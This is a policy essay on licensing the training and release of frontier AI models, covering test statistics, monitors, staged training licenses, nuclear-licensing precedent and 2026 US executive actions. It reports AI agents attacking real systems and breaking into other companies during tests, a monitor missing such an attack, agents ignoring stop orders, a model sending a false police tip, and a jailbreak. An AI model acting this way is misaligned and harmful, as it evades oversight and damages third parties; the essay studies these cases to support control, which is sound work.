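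A popular model may handle 50 million tasks a day. If it failed seriously once in every million tasks, it would do so 50 times a day, or about 18,000 times a year. Anthropic gave 0.01% as an upper limit for its rare cases. At that rate there could be 5,000 such cases a day, although most would probably do no harm.

To be 95% confident that the expected number of failures during the license period is below one, a developer would need to run about three trials without a failure for every task the model will perform in that period. For a model that performs 50 million tasks a day, a one-year license would require about 55 billion trials, which would take 150 years at a million trials a day. If a narrower license allowed the model only 10,000 tasks a day in which a failure could be serious, such as changing a power company's software, about 11 million trials would be enough, and they would take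 11 days at the same rate.

Engineers avoid impossible amounts of testing by building in redundancy. Clymer and colleagues give the example of a car with separate brakes on each wheel, so that one snapped cable does not cause a crash. If an AI agent misbehaves once in 10,000 tasks and a monitor misses one bad action in 1,000, both fail on only one task in 10 million, and the developer can check each rate with a few tens of thousands of trials. But multiplying the rates works only if the failures are unrelated. When Anthropic ran some of its newer monitors on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, one type missed the attack because it relied on the model's written reasoning that the environment was simulated, the same bad reasoning that had led to the attack.

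The trials may not be independent either. If testers write 300 scenarios and have software produce 10,000 variations of each, the resulting three million trials may give little more information than 300 would. In real use, every copy of a model has the same weights and flaws. One of Anthropic's four incidents consisted of four runs of the same evaluation, and all four attacked the same real company. In a group of agents, one agent's discovery can also change what hundreds of others do, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

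The formula also assumes that the trials resemble real use. After the incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. The incidents involved seven runs, so if each run counts as one transcript, the rate was about one in 69 million. But when researchers recreated elements of the Mythos 5 incident, the model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, still did so about 30% of the time. The rate in the transcripts is much lower because models very rarely face an impossible hacking task with an open internet connection. A license based on that rate would be safe only as long as the situation stayed rare.

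Developers are getting better at making tests resemble real use. In June 2026 OpenAI described Deployment Simulation, a method that uses past conversations to predict how a new model will behave after launch. AI Brief (2026) reports that OpenAI analyzed about 1.3 million conversations and that the median prediction was off by a factor of 1.5. With an error of that size, a predicted rate of 10 in a million would mean a true rate of about 7 or 15 in a million. This is accurate enough for many licensing decisions, but only for failures common enough to appear in the sample. The Daily Pac's *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026) reports more mixed results when OpenAI compared the method with assuming that the new model would behave like the old one. Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test, so even realistic tasks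 can give a misleading rate.

A developer whose model fails a test can train it further and repeat the test until the model passes, but passing then provides little evidence about how the model will behave in other situations. Anthropic has added tests modeled on the 2026 incidents and acknowledges that other gaps are likely. A licensing body could keep some tests secret and require new ones after every major repair.

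### Weighing the risk against the benefit

No amount of testing will bring the risk to zero, so a licensing body needs a rule for how much risk to accept. The simplest is to grant the license if

*p* × *L* < *B*

where *p* is now the probability of a serious failure during the license period, *L* is the loss if it happens, and *B* is the benefit of granting the license rather than refusing it. The table uses invented figures to show how the decision changes.

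| Case | Probability of serious failure | Loss | Expected loss | Benefit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong evidence of control | 0.1% | $1 trillion | $1 billion | $5 billion | Grant |
| Weak evidence of control | 1% | $1 trillion | $10 billion | $5 billion | Refuse |
| A better-behaved but much more capable model | 0.05% | $20 trillion | $10 billion | $5 billion | Refuse |
| The model with weak evidence, limited to vetted users and isolated computers | 0.1% | $1 trillion | $1 billion | $2 billion | Grant with conditions |

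The more capable model in the table is less likely to fail than any of the others, yet it does not get a license. *Section 4a*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a similar real case. Anthropic called that model its best-aligned so far by a significant margin, but also thought it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it had released, because a more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves. A fixed limit such as 0.1% would not account for this greater damage, so Clymer and colleagues recommend lower limits for worse outcomes.

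The same reasoning shows when modest testing is enough. If the model's only serious failure is deleting a customer's file, at a cost of $100 each time, even 50 failures a day would cost under $2 million a year. Three million clean trials would then easily justify a license. The same number would be far too few if a single failure could shut down a hospital network.

Officials will rarely know the probability of a serious failure, but they can average over the estimates they find plausible. Suppose an official is 90% sure that the probability is only 0.01% but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 5%. The average is about 0.5%, almost all of it from the 5% estimate. If a failure could cause a loss of $1 trillion, the expected loss is slightly more than the $5 billion benefit, so the official should refuse, despite thinking that the model is probably safe. The developer could reverse the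 decision with evidence that rules out the 5% estimate. More evidence for the 0.01% estimate would help only if it did that.

The benefit is also easy to misjudge. Refusing a license usually only delays a model, and customers can often use an older one in the meantime. The relevant benefit is what the public gains from having this model now, which may be much less than the total value of AI. But if a model could speed up work on a deadly disease, a three-month delay could lead to many deaths. The rule works worst for losses that nobody can put a value on, such as a permanent loss of human control over AI. For those, a legislature might prefer to set a maximum probability and leave the benefit out.

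### Deciding without an agreed standard

Nobody has agreed on what counts as proof that a model can be controlled, which is the obvious objection to requiring it. By March 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute had concluded that it was not yet possible to build full safety cases for risks such as loss of control from much more advanced models. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (November 2026) finds that existing work mostly measures isolated kinds of failure and leaves unclear how to combine them into an overall risk. It proposes 13 measurable aspects, grouped under misaligned motives, the capability to cause harm, and evasion of monitoring. Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic's decisions about risk thresholds are mostly good, writes that the company gathers a lot of data "and then we vibe". If a regulator decided that way, its grounds would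 be vague and a court would find them hard to check.

The best reply is that a license puts the burden of proof on the applicant, so officials do not have to measure the probability of losing control. If nobody can tell whether that probability is low enough, officials refuse the license. Developers already make decisions under the same uncertainty. OpenAI, for example, now has an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use. Licensing would move part of that decision to someone who does not profit from approving the model.

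But a burden that no applicant can meet is a ban, and if Congress wants a ban it should enact one openly. A licensing body would have to publish what it expects, even if only in crude terms. It could, for instance, refuse a license when staff failed to stop running agents in an unannounced drill, when the developer could not explain a serious incident, or when the tests left out the kind of work the model would do. None of these requires a theory of alignment. Clymer and colleagues would turn such guidelines into fixed standards where possible. Feakins and colleagues object that fixed standards defeat the purpose of a safety case, which is to fit the argument to the system. Requiring a safety case in addition to fixed minimum standards would meet most of both concerns, but it would add paperwork.

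The license would also have to change as new evidence arrives. Clymer and colleagues want auditors to keep checking whether a safety case still holds, and regulators to revoke approval immediately if it does not. In July 2026, such a license would have allowed officials to respond to Anthropic's incidents without deciding whether Mythos 5 was safe in general. They could have left the product on sale with its filters but suspended permission to run cybersecurity evaluations until the company showed that the test computers had no route to the internet.

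## What a developer could show before training begins

Before training begins, there is no model to test, so an official deciding whether to allow a training run can instead examine the developer's earlier models, its forecast for the new one, the training site, and the plan for the run. Most of this evidence is about the developer rather than the model, but it can support some decisions.

Anthropic recently postponed pre-training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to work on safeguards, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei said the company would wait longer if it was still not satisfied. Anthropic evidently thinks it can tell whether it is ready for a training run before starting one. Under a training license, a public authority would make the final decision.

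### Results from the previous model

Bad results from a developer's last model are strong evidence against letting it train a more capable one. If the developer's current agents keep working after staff tell them to stop, for example, an official has a good reason to refuse permission. Good results are much weaker evidence in favor, because they show only that the developer could control a less capable model than the one it plans to train.

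Behavior can also change sharply between models. In Anthropic's re-creation of the Mythos 5 incident, two newer models took severely harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5 had. A prediction based on Mythos 5 would have greatly overestimated how often they would do so, and the next change could be for the worse.

An early draft of California's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, would have let a developer determine before training that a model qualified for a "limited duty exemption". One way to qualify was to conclude that the new model would do no better on relevant benchmarks than a model that was already exempt. This test suits a company catching up with others, but not a frontier developer, which expects to exceed every earlier model. The legislature later dropped the exemption. The version it passed in 2024 instead required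 developers, before training a model, to have a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down fully. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

### Forecasts from scaling

Developers forecast a large model's performance by training a series of small ones. They measure each model's loss, which is a score for how badly it predicts the next piece of text, and fit a curve such as

*L*(*C*) = *E* + *A* × *C*^(−*α*)

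Here *C* is training compute, *E* is the loss that no amount of compute would remove, and *A* and *α* come from the small models. If *α* is 0.05, ten times as much compute cuts the removable part of the loss by about 11%. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth as much compute.

A licensing body needs to know what a model will be able to do, and predicted loss is a poor guide to that because a small improvement on each step of a long task can greatly raise the chance of completing it. Suppose a break-in takes 100 steps and the model has to get every one right. A model that gets 95% of individual steps right will complete about 0.6% of break-ins, while one that gets 99% right will complete about 37%. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's success on some coding problems, but said that other abilities were harder to predict.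 Reinforcement learning adds uncertainty because its results depend on which tasks the developer chooses. Even if officials had a perfect forecast of a model's ability to escape, they still wouldn't know whether it would try.

Forecasts are more useful when the developer commits to them. It could predict a range for each dangerous ability and agree to stop training if the model exceeds it. The developer would have a reason to forecast honestly, because forecasting too low would risk an expensive halt and forecasting too high would bring stricter containment from the start. Officials could also compare each company's past forecasts with its results and require companies with poor records to train in smaller steps.

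### The training site and the plan

The site is the one part of the application that officials can inspect directly. They can check whether the training computers have a route to the internet, who can copy the weights, and whether the model's agents can reach the shutdown controls. They can hire experts to attack the site with help from the developer's best current model. They can also run an unannounced drill to see how quickly staff stop several hundred agents.

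Inspectors would probably find plenty to fix. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI*, a newsletter post about Anthropic's plans, that the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, many of them found by its models. The number of serious issues matters more than the total, but the total also suggests the main weakness of a site inspection, which is that a more capable model may find flaws that both the inspectors and the previous model missed.

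A plan for the training run would specify when training pauses, what testers measure at each pause, which results end the run, and who has the authority to end it. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, similarly called for new tests whenever effective compute, which adjusts for better algorithms, grew fourfold. Such a plan would bind the developer only if officials could enforce it. The tests can also mislead, because a partly trained model may fail at a task that it could do after a few days of extra training. Testers would need to give a saved copy that extra training before concluding that the model lacked the ability.

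### Two-step licensing of nuclear reactors

Nuclear regulators faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when companies wanted to build types of reactor that nobody had operated commercially. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, a company needed a construction permit to build a reactor and later an operating license to run it. The Atomic Energy Commission's rules let an applicant for a construction permit leave some technical questions open as long as it answered them later.

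The Power Reactor Development Company used this procedure to get a provisional permit for a breeder reactor in Michigan, about 30 miles from Detroit. The government's safety advisers had reported in 1956 that they did not yet know enough to be sure the reactor could run safely there. Labor unions challenged the permit, and in 1960 an appeals court set it aside. *Atomic Energy Law*, a note in the *Michigan Law Review*, explains that the court required the safety findings for construction to be identical to those for operation. Under that ruling, the company would have had to prove the safety of a reactor that its engineers had not finished designing.

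The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision 7–2 in 1961. In *Power Reactor Co. v. Electricians*, it held that at the first step the Commission needed only "reasonable assurance" that the company could build and operate a reactor of this general type at this site without undue risk to the public. The Commission could leave the definitive safety finding until the company applied to operate the reactor.

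The appeals court's rule would amount to a ban if Congress applied it to AI, since no developer can prove that it will control a model it has not trained. The Supreme Court's rule suggests a workable alternative, in which an official could ask for reasonable assurance that the developer can train this general kind of model at this site without losing control of it, and postpone the full showing until there is a model to examine.

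The U.S. Supreme Court's two dissenters, William Douglas and Hugo Black, thought this left the safety decision too late. They argued that the Act treated a construction permit as a license, and that a finished plant would get its operating license unless someone showed good cause against it. Douglas also warned that after a company had invested millions, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant". The majority replied that the company was building at its own risk and that its spending could not count in its favor.

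Later experience partly supports Douglas. Regulators rarely refused a license at the operating stage. In January 1984 a licensing board refused one for the nearly finished Byron plant in Illinois because it wasn't confident in the quality of the construction, but the plant got its license later that year after more hearings. The Michigan reactor got permission to operate in 1963. Three years later a loose piece of metal blocked its coolant and part of the fuel melted, though nobody was hurt. The safety review of the finished reactor had missed the problem too.

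In 1989 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over licensing, created a combined license for building and operating a plant. The license lists in advance the inspections and tests that the plant must pass before the company loads fuel. This weakens the momentum toward approval that worried Douglas, because officials decide what counts as passing before the company has spent the money to build. An AI license could likewise set the required test results before the developer spends the money to train a model.

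### Why a half-trained model is different

The two-step system works for nuclear reactors because a reactor without fuel cannot melt down, so an official can refuse the operating license after construction and the public remains safe. A half-trained model may already be dangerous, because it uses software tools during reinforcement learning.

The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents shows that a model's official stage of development may matter little. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the agents reached Modal Labs as well as Hugging Face, and that Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause its model training. The agents were taking a test, but an unfinished model with the same tools and poorly sealed computers could have done the same during training.

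The closest equivalent to loading fuel is first giving the model tools. During pre-training, a model predicts text and cannot send commands to other computers. If the developer needed fresh permission before giving it tools, the second step would come roughly when the danger of escape begins. The danger of theft begins earlier, because a criminal who copied the weights after pre-training could do the remaining training himself, so the site must be adequately secure from the first day.

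Starting up a finished reactor is in some ways a better comparison than building one. Operators first run it at a few percent of full power, check their measurements, and then raise the power in steps. A developer could likewise begin reinforcement learning with few tools on sealed computers and add tools as the results came in. Engineers can calculate fairly well how a reactor at 5% power will behave at 10%, but developers have no comparable theory for models. Unlike a reactor, a model also sometimes behaves differently when inspectors are watching.

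### Proposals that reach training

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) connected licensing with control. It considered licenses for developing models as well as deploying them, and called for risk assessments to draw on evaluations of both dangerous capabilities and controllability. It left the detailed standards for later.

The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, drafted the idea as a bill in its *Model Legislation* (2024). The bill would create a dedicated federal office to issue permits, monitor hardware and hold emergency powers. It would sort AI systems into tiers of concern by training compute and benchmark performance, and a developer would need a permit to train a system in the higher tiers. The bill is the clearest early example of a true training license. Monitoring hardware makes such a license easier to enforce, because tens of thousands of chips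 are hard to hide.

The debate turned back toward training on July 28, 2026, when AI company employees published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as a request for government help in building tools to slow AI development if that became necessary. The signatories did not ask for an immediate slowdown or for licensing. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses "pacing" to mean moderating when AIs above a given capability level are developed in a jurisdiction. A license to train is one way to do that, since officials can delay a training run until the developer is ready.

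In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines legislation based on risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on the speed of self-improvement, and pacing. As Parekh summarizes the plan, developers would assess risk each time they started to train a frontier model, and government or licensed testers could block internal training. Models whose capabilities had outgrown their safety and security could not go ahead. This would in effect be a training license, and one of the grounds for refusing it would be close to loss of control.

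The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would regulate training by setting limits rather than by requiring an application. Hashim and colleagues quote a provision that would let CAISI make companies adhere to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs". Officials can check compliance with a limit on inputs before training begins. They could, for example, restrict a developer's next run to three times the compute of its last. A limit on capabilities addresses the danger more directly, but nobody can tell whether a run has exceeded it until there is a partly trained model to test.

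Hashim and colleagues think the act's requirement for human oversight would allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. Together with the tests before internal deployment, this power could make training depend on evidence of control, even though a developer would not have to apply before every run. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs also promised civil penalties for violations when it announced the outline in November (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

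A developer could complete six three-month training runs, each building on the last, in the 18 months before most of the act took effect. During that time, the Commerce Secretary would have to rely mainly on emergency orders. Congress could shorten the gap by first bringing into force the simplest requirements, such as shutdown drills and site inspections, which do not need new science.

Stan (2026) reports in *'Civilizational extinction risk': Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act* that Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, plans a bill to ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, with criminal penalties. Under such a ban, no single developer could win permission by producing better evidence, because all developers would have to wait for the government.

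### When training has no clear beginning

A rule that requires permission to train assumes that training starts on a particular day. But a developer can keep improving a model with reinforcement learning long after staff and customers have begun using it. Suppose a developer starts with a model trained on 4 × 10^26 operations and adds 2 × 10^25 every week. No single week looks like a frontier training run, but after 20 weeks the developer has doubled the total. A statute could deal with this by counting the compute added since the last approval. If it required a review after every additional 10^26 operations, this developer would need one every five weeks.

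Counting compute works less well when AI does much of the research. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had in 2021–2025, and that agents could delegate hours of work to other agents. Such agents could, for example, run 5,000 small experiments of 10^22 operations each, or 5 × 10^25 in all, and discover a training method that is three times as efficient. The developer could then use 9 × 10^25 operations to train a model that performs like an older one trained with 2.7 × 10^26. Under a threshold of 10^26, neither the research nor the new model would need permission.

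A company license could cover the research itself by requiring an employee to approve every run above a modest size, barring agents from starting such runs by themselves, and making the company record how much research nobody reviewed. A bill from George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, would help with that record. According to his office's *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, federal evaluators could ask developers to estimate how much AI development work was completed without human review. The bill would give officials better information but would not give them power to stop a developer's work.

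A waiting period avoids the need to define a training run. Anthropic has said it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. BNN Bloomberg reports that Amodei recommends a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days. If developers had to wait before using each new model to help build the next, a 14-day period would allow at most 26 generations a year and a 90-day period about four. The wait would therefore matter most if AI research became extremely fast.

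Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks a 14-day wait is hopelessly short. He imagines that six more generations might follow once self-improvement takes off, and six waits of 14 days would add only 12 weeks. A waiting period also ends on schedule whatever the developer has learned, much like the 60-day deadline in the 1938 drug law. Under a license, the developer would have to wait until it produced satisfactory evidence.

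Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take a slowdown of many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and would therefore probably need an international agreement. This is a serious objection to relying on domestic licensing alone, but there is still reason to prevent an American developer from training a model at a site where its staff cannot stop the agents they already have.

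### A staged license for one run

Suppose a developer trained its last model with 4 × 10^26 operations. For its next model, it plans to use 10^27 for pre-training and 5 × 10^26 for reinforcement learning. It has 200,000 chips, each sustaining 10^15 operations per second, so it can perform about 1.7 × 10^25 operations a day and finish in 87 days. At $2 per chip per hour, the run costs $9.6 million a day.

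The license divides the training run into stages. At the end of each stage, testers let a saved copy of the model practice and then have it attempt 100 simulated break-ins. The previous model completed 30 of them. Before training starts on day 0, the developer must forecast the score for every stage. All the figures are invented, and the day count excludes testing time.

| Stopping point | Day | Spent so far | Forecast score | Halt if above | Also needed to continue |
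|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | $0 | None | None | Staff stop 300 agents of the previous model within a minute; hired attackers fail to copy its weights |
| Compute equals the last model's | 23 | $222 million | 20–30 | 35 | Records show no unauthorized access to the weights |
| End of pre-training, before the model gets tools | 58 | $556 million | 35–45 | 50 | Hired attackers fail to get out of the sealed computers |
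| After 10^26 operations of reinforcement learning | 64 | $611 million | 45–55 | 60 | No escape attempt in 3,000 trials |
| End of training, before staff use the model | 87 | $833 million | 60–75 | 80 | No escape attempt in 30,000 new trials; staff pass the drill with the new model |

Now suppose the model scores 28 at the first test and 58 at the end of pre-training, well above the forecast. The run halts even though the model has done nothing wrong. The high score means the developer understands the model less well than it thought and designed the sealed computers for a weaker one. Officials could let the run resume once the developer had explained the result, revised its forecasts and strengthened the containment. A 14-day halt would cost about $134 million if the chips sat idle, but the developer could use many of them for other work.

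After the run resumes, the model tries to reach a blocked server in four of the 3,000 trials, or about 0.13%. If the rest of the training involved 10 million similar tasks, the developer could expect about 13,000 attempts, and only one would have to succeed. Under the license, the developer must stop the run again. It can go back to the copy it saved on day 58, change the rewards or tasks that seem to have encouraged the behavior, and try again. It loses six days of reinforcement learning, worth about $56 million. If nobody had tested the model until day 87, the developer would have lost all 29 days, worth about $278 million, and the model would have had nearly five times as much training to find a way out.

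By the earlier calculation, a model with no failures in 3,000 trials could still plausibly have a failure rate as high as one in 1,000, so it should stay on sealed computers even if it passes. The hardest decision would come at the end of pre-training, when the developer has spent two-thirds of its money and officials have seen almost nothing of how the model behaves as an agent. Officials will find it easier to enforce a limit of 50 if they wrote it into the license on day 0.

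## How the executive branch controlled model releases in 2026

No developer has yet trained a model under a license like that one. In June 2026, however, the federal government began deciding when the public could use certain frontier models. It relied on export controls, requests to companies, and a voluntary program whose terms it did not publish. Critics call this de facto licensing, meaning that the government controls releases as it would under a license, but without a statute that creates one. The policy began as a response to misuse, so it can show whether officials who start with misuse go on to ask for evidence of control.

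### The Mythos announcement and the June executive order

Anthropic, not the government, held back the first model, Mythos. The company announced it in April but kept it from the public because of its hacking ability. *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, from the newsletter binarybreakaway (2026), traces the later executive order to that decision.

The announcement changed minds in Washington. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), an essay from the legal research group LawAI, says the administration had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI, but senior officials then considered mandatory licensing modeled on the FDA's. In May, President Trump postponed signing an order because he worried that such a policy could weaken America's technological lead, according to *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal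 vetting* (O'Brien, 2026). The May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before its developer shared it with other trusted partners. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the signed order allows 30, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

The June 2 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is mainly about hacking. It directs agencies to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then volunteer to give the government early access and work with officials to choose the trusted partners that get the model next. The order mentions AI agents once, in a section on prosecuting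 people who use AI to break into computers. It does not address whether a developer can monitor, correct or stop its own model.

The order disclaims any mandatory licensing requirement, but the disclaimer limits only what the section on frontier models authorizes. Another clause preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

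### Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12 the department applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable 5, which was open to the public, and to Mythos 5, its less strictly filtered counterpart. Export controls restrict what may go to foreign countries or foreign nationals, and giving a foreign national access to technology can count as an export even inside the United States. Bullock explains that the decision barred Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use Fable 5. In practice Anthropic had to withdraw the model from everyone, because a company selling access over the internet cannot easily check every user's nationality.

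The government acted because of a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) reports that another company discovered the jailbreak and alerted officials who had not taken part in earlier safety evaluations. According to a *Wall Street Journal* headline that Sexton cites, talks between Amazon's chief executive and US officials triggered the crackdown. Sexton says no systematic evaluation had shown Fable 5 to be riskier than other models.

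The risk was misuse, because a jailbreak lets a user get help that the filters would otherwise block. The government eventually lifted the restrictions, but Sexton complains that it did not explain why or say what changes had made the model safe. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Anthropic had to fix the jailbreak, pass a new test or simply wait.

### The GPT-5.6 delay and the August framework

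OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26, two weeks after the export controls. Instead it started with a preview for a small group of partners. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a critique from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, quotes Altman's announcement, which began "Bad news: at the request of the US government". On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch, so the delay lasted 12 days.

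The government made only a request and used no formal power. OpenAI said it had previewed its plans and the models' capabilities for officials and told them which partners were taking part. In the statements the Center quotes, no one names a specific risk or a test that GPT-5.6 had to pass. The arrangement closely resembled the trusted-partner program in the June order, although agencies had not finished designing that program.

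They reportedly finished in early August, and the administration declined to publish the result. Several senators wrote to ask for details. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a developer could train its model to do well or badly on a benchmark it had seen. But the government could explain who decides, how long a decision takes and what follows a bad result without revealing any test questions.

### The SI Force and its deadlines

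During the summer, attention shifted from what hackers might do with a model to what models had already done. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents of their own. On September 29 Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

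- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and that keep it from accessing technical systems in unintended ways
- an internal team to check that the controls work
- an independent outside auditor
- a committee of the company's board to receive the reports and make sure that someone fixes the problems

The auditors would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026). This is close to assessing whether a company can control its models. But the accord creates no legal duties. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves.

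Days later, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new task force called the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force, as Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports. The task force's first action followed a disclosure by Anthropic. One of the company's test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public State Department form, and Philadelphia police said an Anthropic model had sent them a false tip about a homicide. The State Department processed none of the applications, and the model did not hack the department's systems.

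The task force responded that companies must disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," its leaders wrote in a statement, which *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) printed in full. The statement cites no statute and sets no penalty. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) called the demand a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI companies.

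The SI Force adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle AI. It also commissioned a report from the President's science advisers. One of the report's three subjects is "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The SI Force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, will build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

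On December 3 the task force and the six companies agreed on a schedule. By December 31 each company will hire an outside auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31 each will set minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for finishing the audits. A company could therefore hire its auditor on time and still release a new model before the audit begins.

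### Whether officials asked for evidence of control

The table sets out what the government did at each step and what it wanted in return.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Power used | Risk cited | Evidence or action requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic withholds Mythos | None | Hacking | None |
| June 2 | Executive order | Instructions to agencies; voluntary for developers | Mainly cyberattacks | Early access for testing on a classified cyber benchmark |
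| June 12 | Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export controls | A jailbreak | Not made public |
| June 26 to July 8 | GPT-5.6 preview and clearance | A request | None in the statements quoted | A preview of plans and capabilities; information about early users |
| August | Framework for covered models | Voluntary program | Cyberattacks, judging by the June order | Not made public |
| September 29 | White House accord | Voluntary pledge | Cyber, biological and chemical threats; models that access systems in unintended ways | Internal monitoring and outside audits |
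| October 9 | Demand for incident reports | A statement citing national security | Unauthorized use of government and other systems | Immediate reports and repairs |
| December 3 | Deadlines for the accord | Voluntary pledge | Not specified beyond model safety | An auditor by December 31, and standards by January 31 |

Until September, none of the published steps required evidence that developers could control their models. The cyber benchmark comes closest, because a model that is good at hacking is also better at breaking out of its developer's computers. But the benchmark measures only what a model can do, so two companies' models could get the same score even if one company could stop a thousand runaway agents in a minute and the other could not stop them at all.

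Unlike the June order, the accord covers alignment and training. Mascellino links the accord's language about unintended access to the summer's incidents, so those incidents probably changed what officials asked for.

The government's demands became weaker as they grew broader. It used its only clearly binding power, export controls, in response to a jailbreak. To keep the models themselves under control, it has relied on pledges and on a demand for reports, which has no stated penalty and produces reports after something has gone wrong. The accord sends auditors' findings to a committee of the company's board but does not require a good audit before a release, so a company could release a model even after an auditor found that staff could not stop the company's agents.

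Export controls address misuse better than loss of control because they restrict who may receive a technology. If a model disables the monitoring on its developer's own network, no foreigner has received it, so there may be no export to control. In June, for example, the government restricted access to Mythos 5, and in July Anthropic disclosed that the model had attacked real systems during the company's own testing. A rule about foreign users would not have prevented the attacks if American staff ran the tests.

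### Whether this was licensing

The Center for American Progress argues that "no single step creates a licensing regime, but together they amount to one." By its account, the President now determines what standards frontier models must meet, who gets early access and when companies may release them. Bullock independently describes the Fable decision as the abrupt start of a de facto licensing regime. He takes no firm position on whether the decision was wise, but he objects that the government seemed to be caught by surprise, that it improvised with legally questionable powers not designed for AI, and that Anthropic got no due process.

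The administration says it works with companies voluntarily. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the June order as a way to strengthen cybersecurity and keep the country ahead in AI. *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026) reports that the White House also denied in a social media post that it was conducting AI model oversight. The administration's account is formally accurate, since OpenAI agreed to the delay, the companies signed the accord, and no published rule requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model.

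Under a strict definition, neither episode was licensing. Anthropic had already released Fable 5, so the export controls worked more like a product recall, and OpenAI could legally have launched GPT-5.6 on June 26. But a power to recall products gives the government much of the control that a license would, as *Certified Safe* argued in 2024, and OpenAI had just seen the government use such a power. If OpenAI had thought that ignoring the request carried a one-in-four risk of a 60-day suspension, the expected delay would have been 15 days, slightly longer than the 12 days it waited. A company in that position would probably treat the request as an order.

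De facto licensing therefore fairly describes what happened to GPT-5.6, but how far the practice extends is less clear. The Center wrote in August, before the accord and before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, so it based its argument on one order and one request.

The government also had the control that licensing would give it, but without some of licensing's main benefits. Under a licensing system, a developer has to apply and knows what it must prove. The government published no list of grounds for restricting Anthropic's Fable 5 and no standard for lifting the restrictions. Schiff's MONITOR Act would replace this arrangement with a statutory approval requirement.

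### Secrecy, unequal treatment and political leverage

The Center worries most about what a president could do in secret. For example, officials could give the Republican National Committee early access to a new model as a trusted partner, but not the Democratic National Committee. They could also hold back one company's model while clearing one from a competitor in which the President's family had invested. The Center does not claim that either has happened. It allows that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

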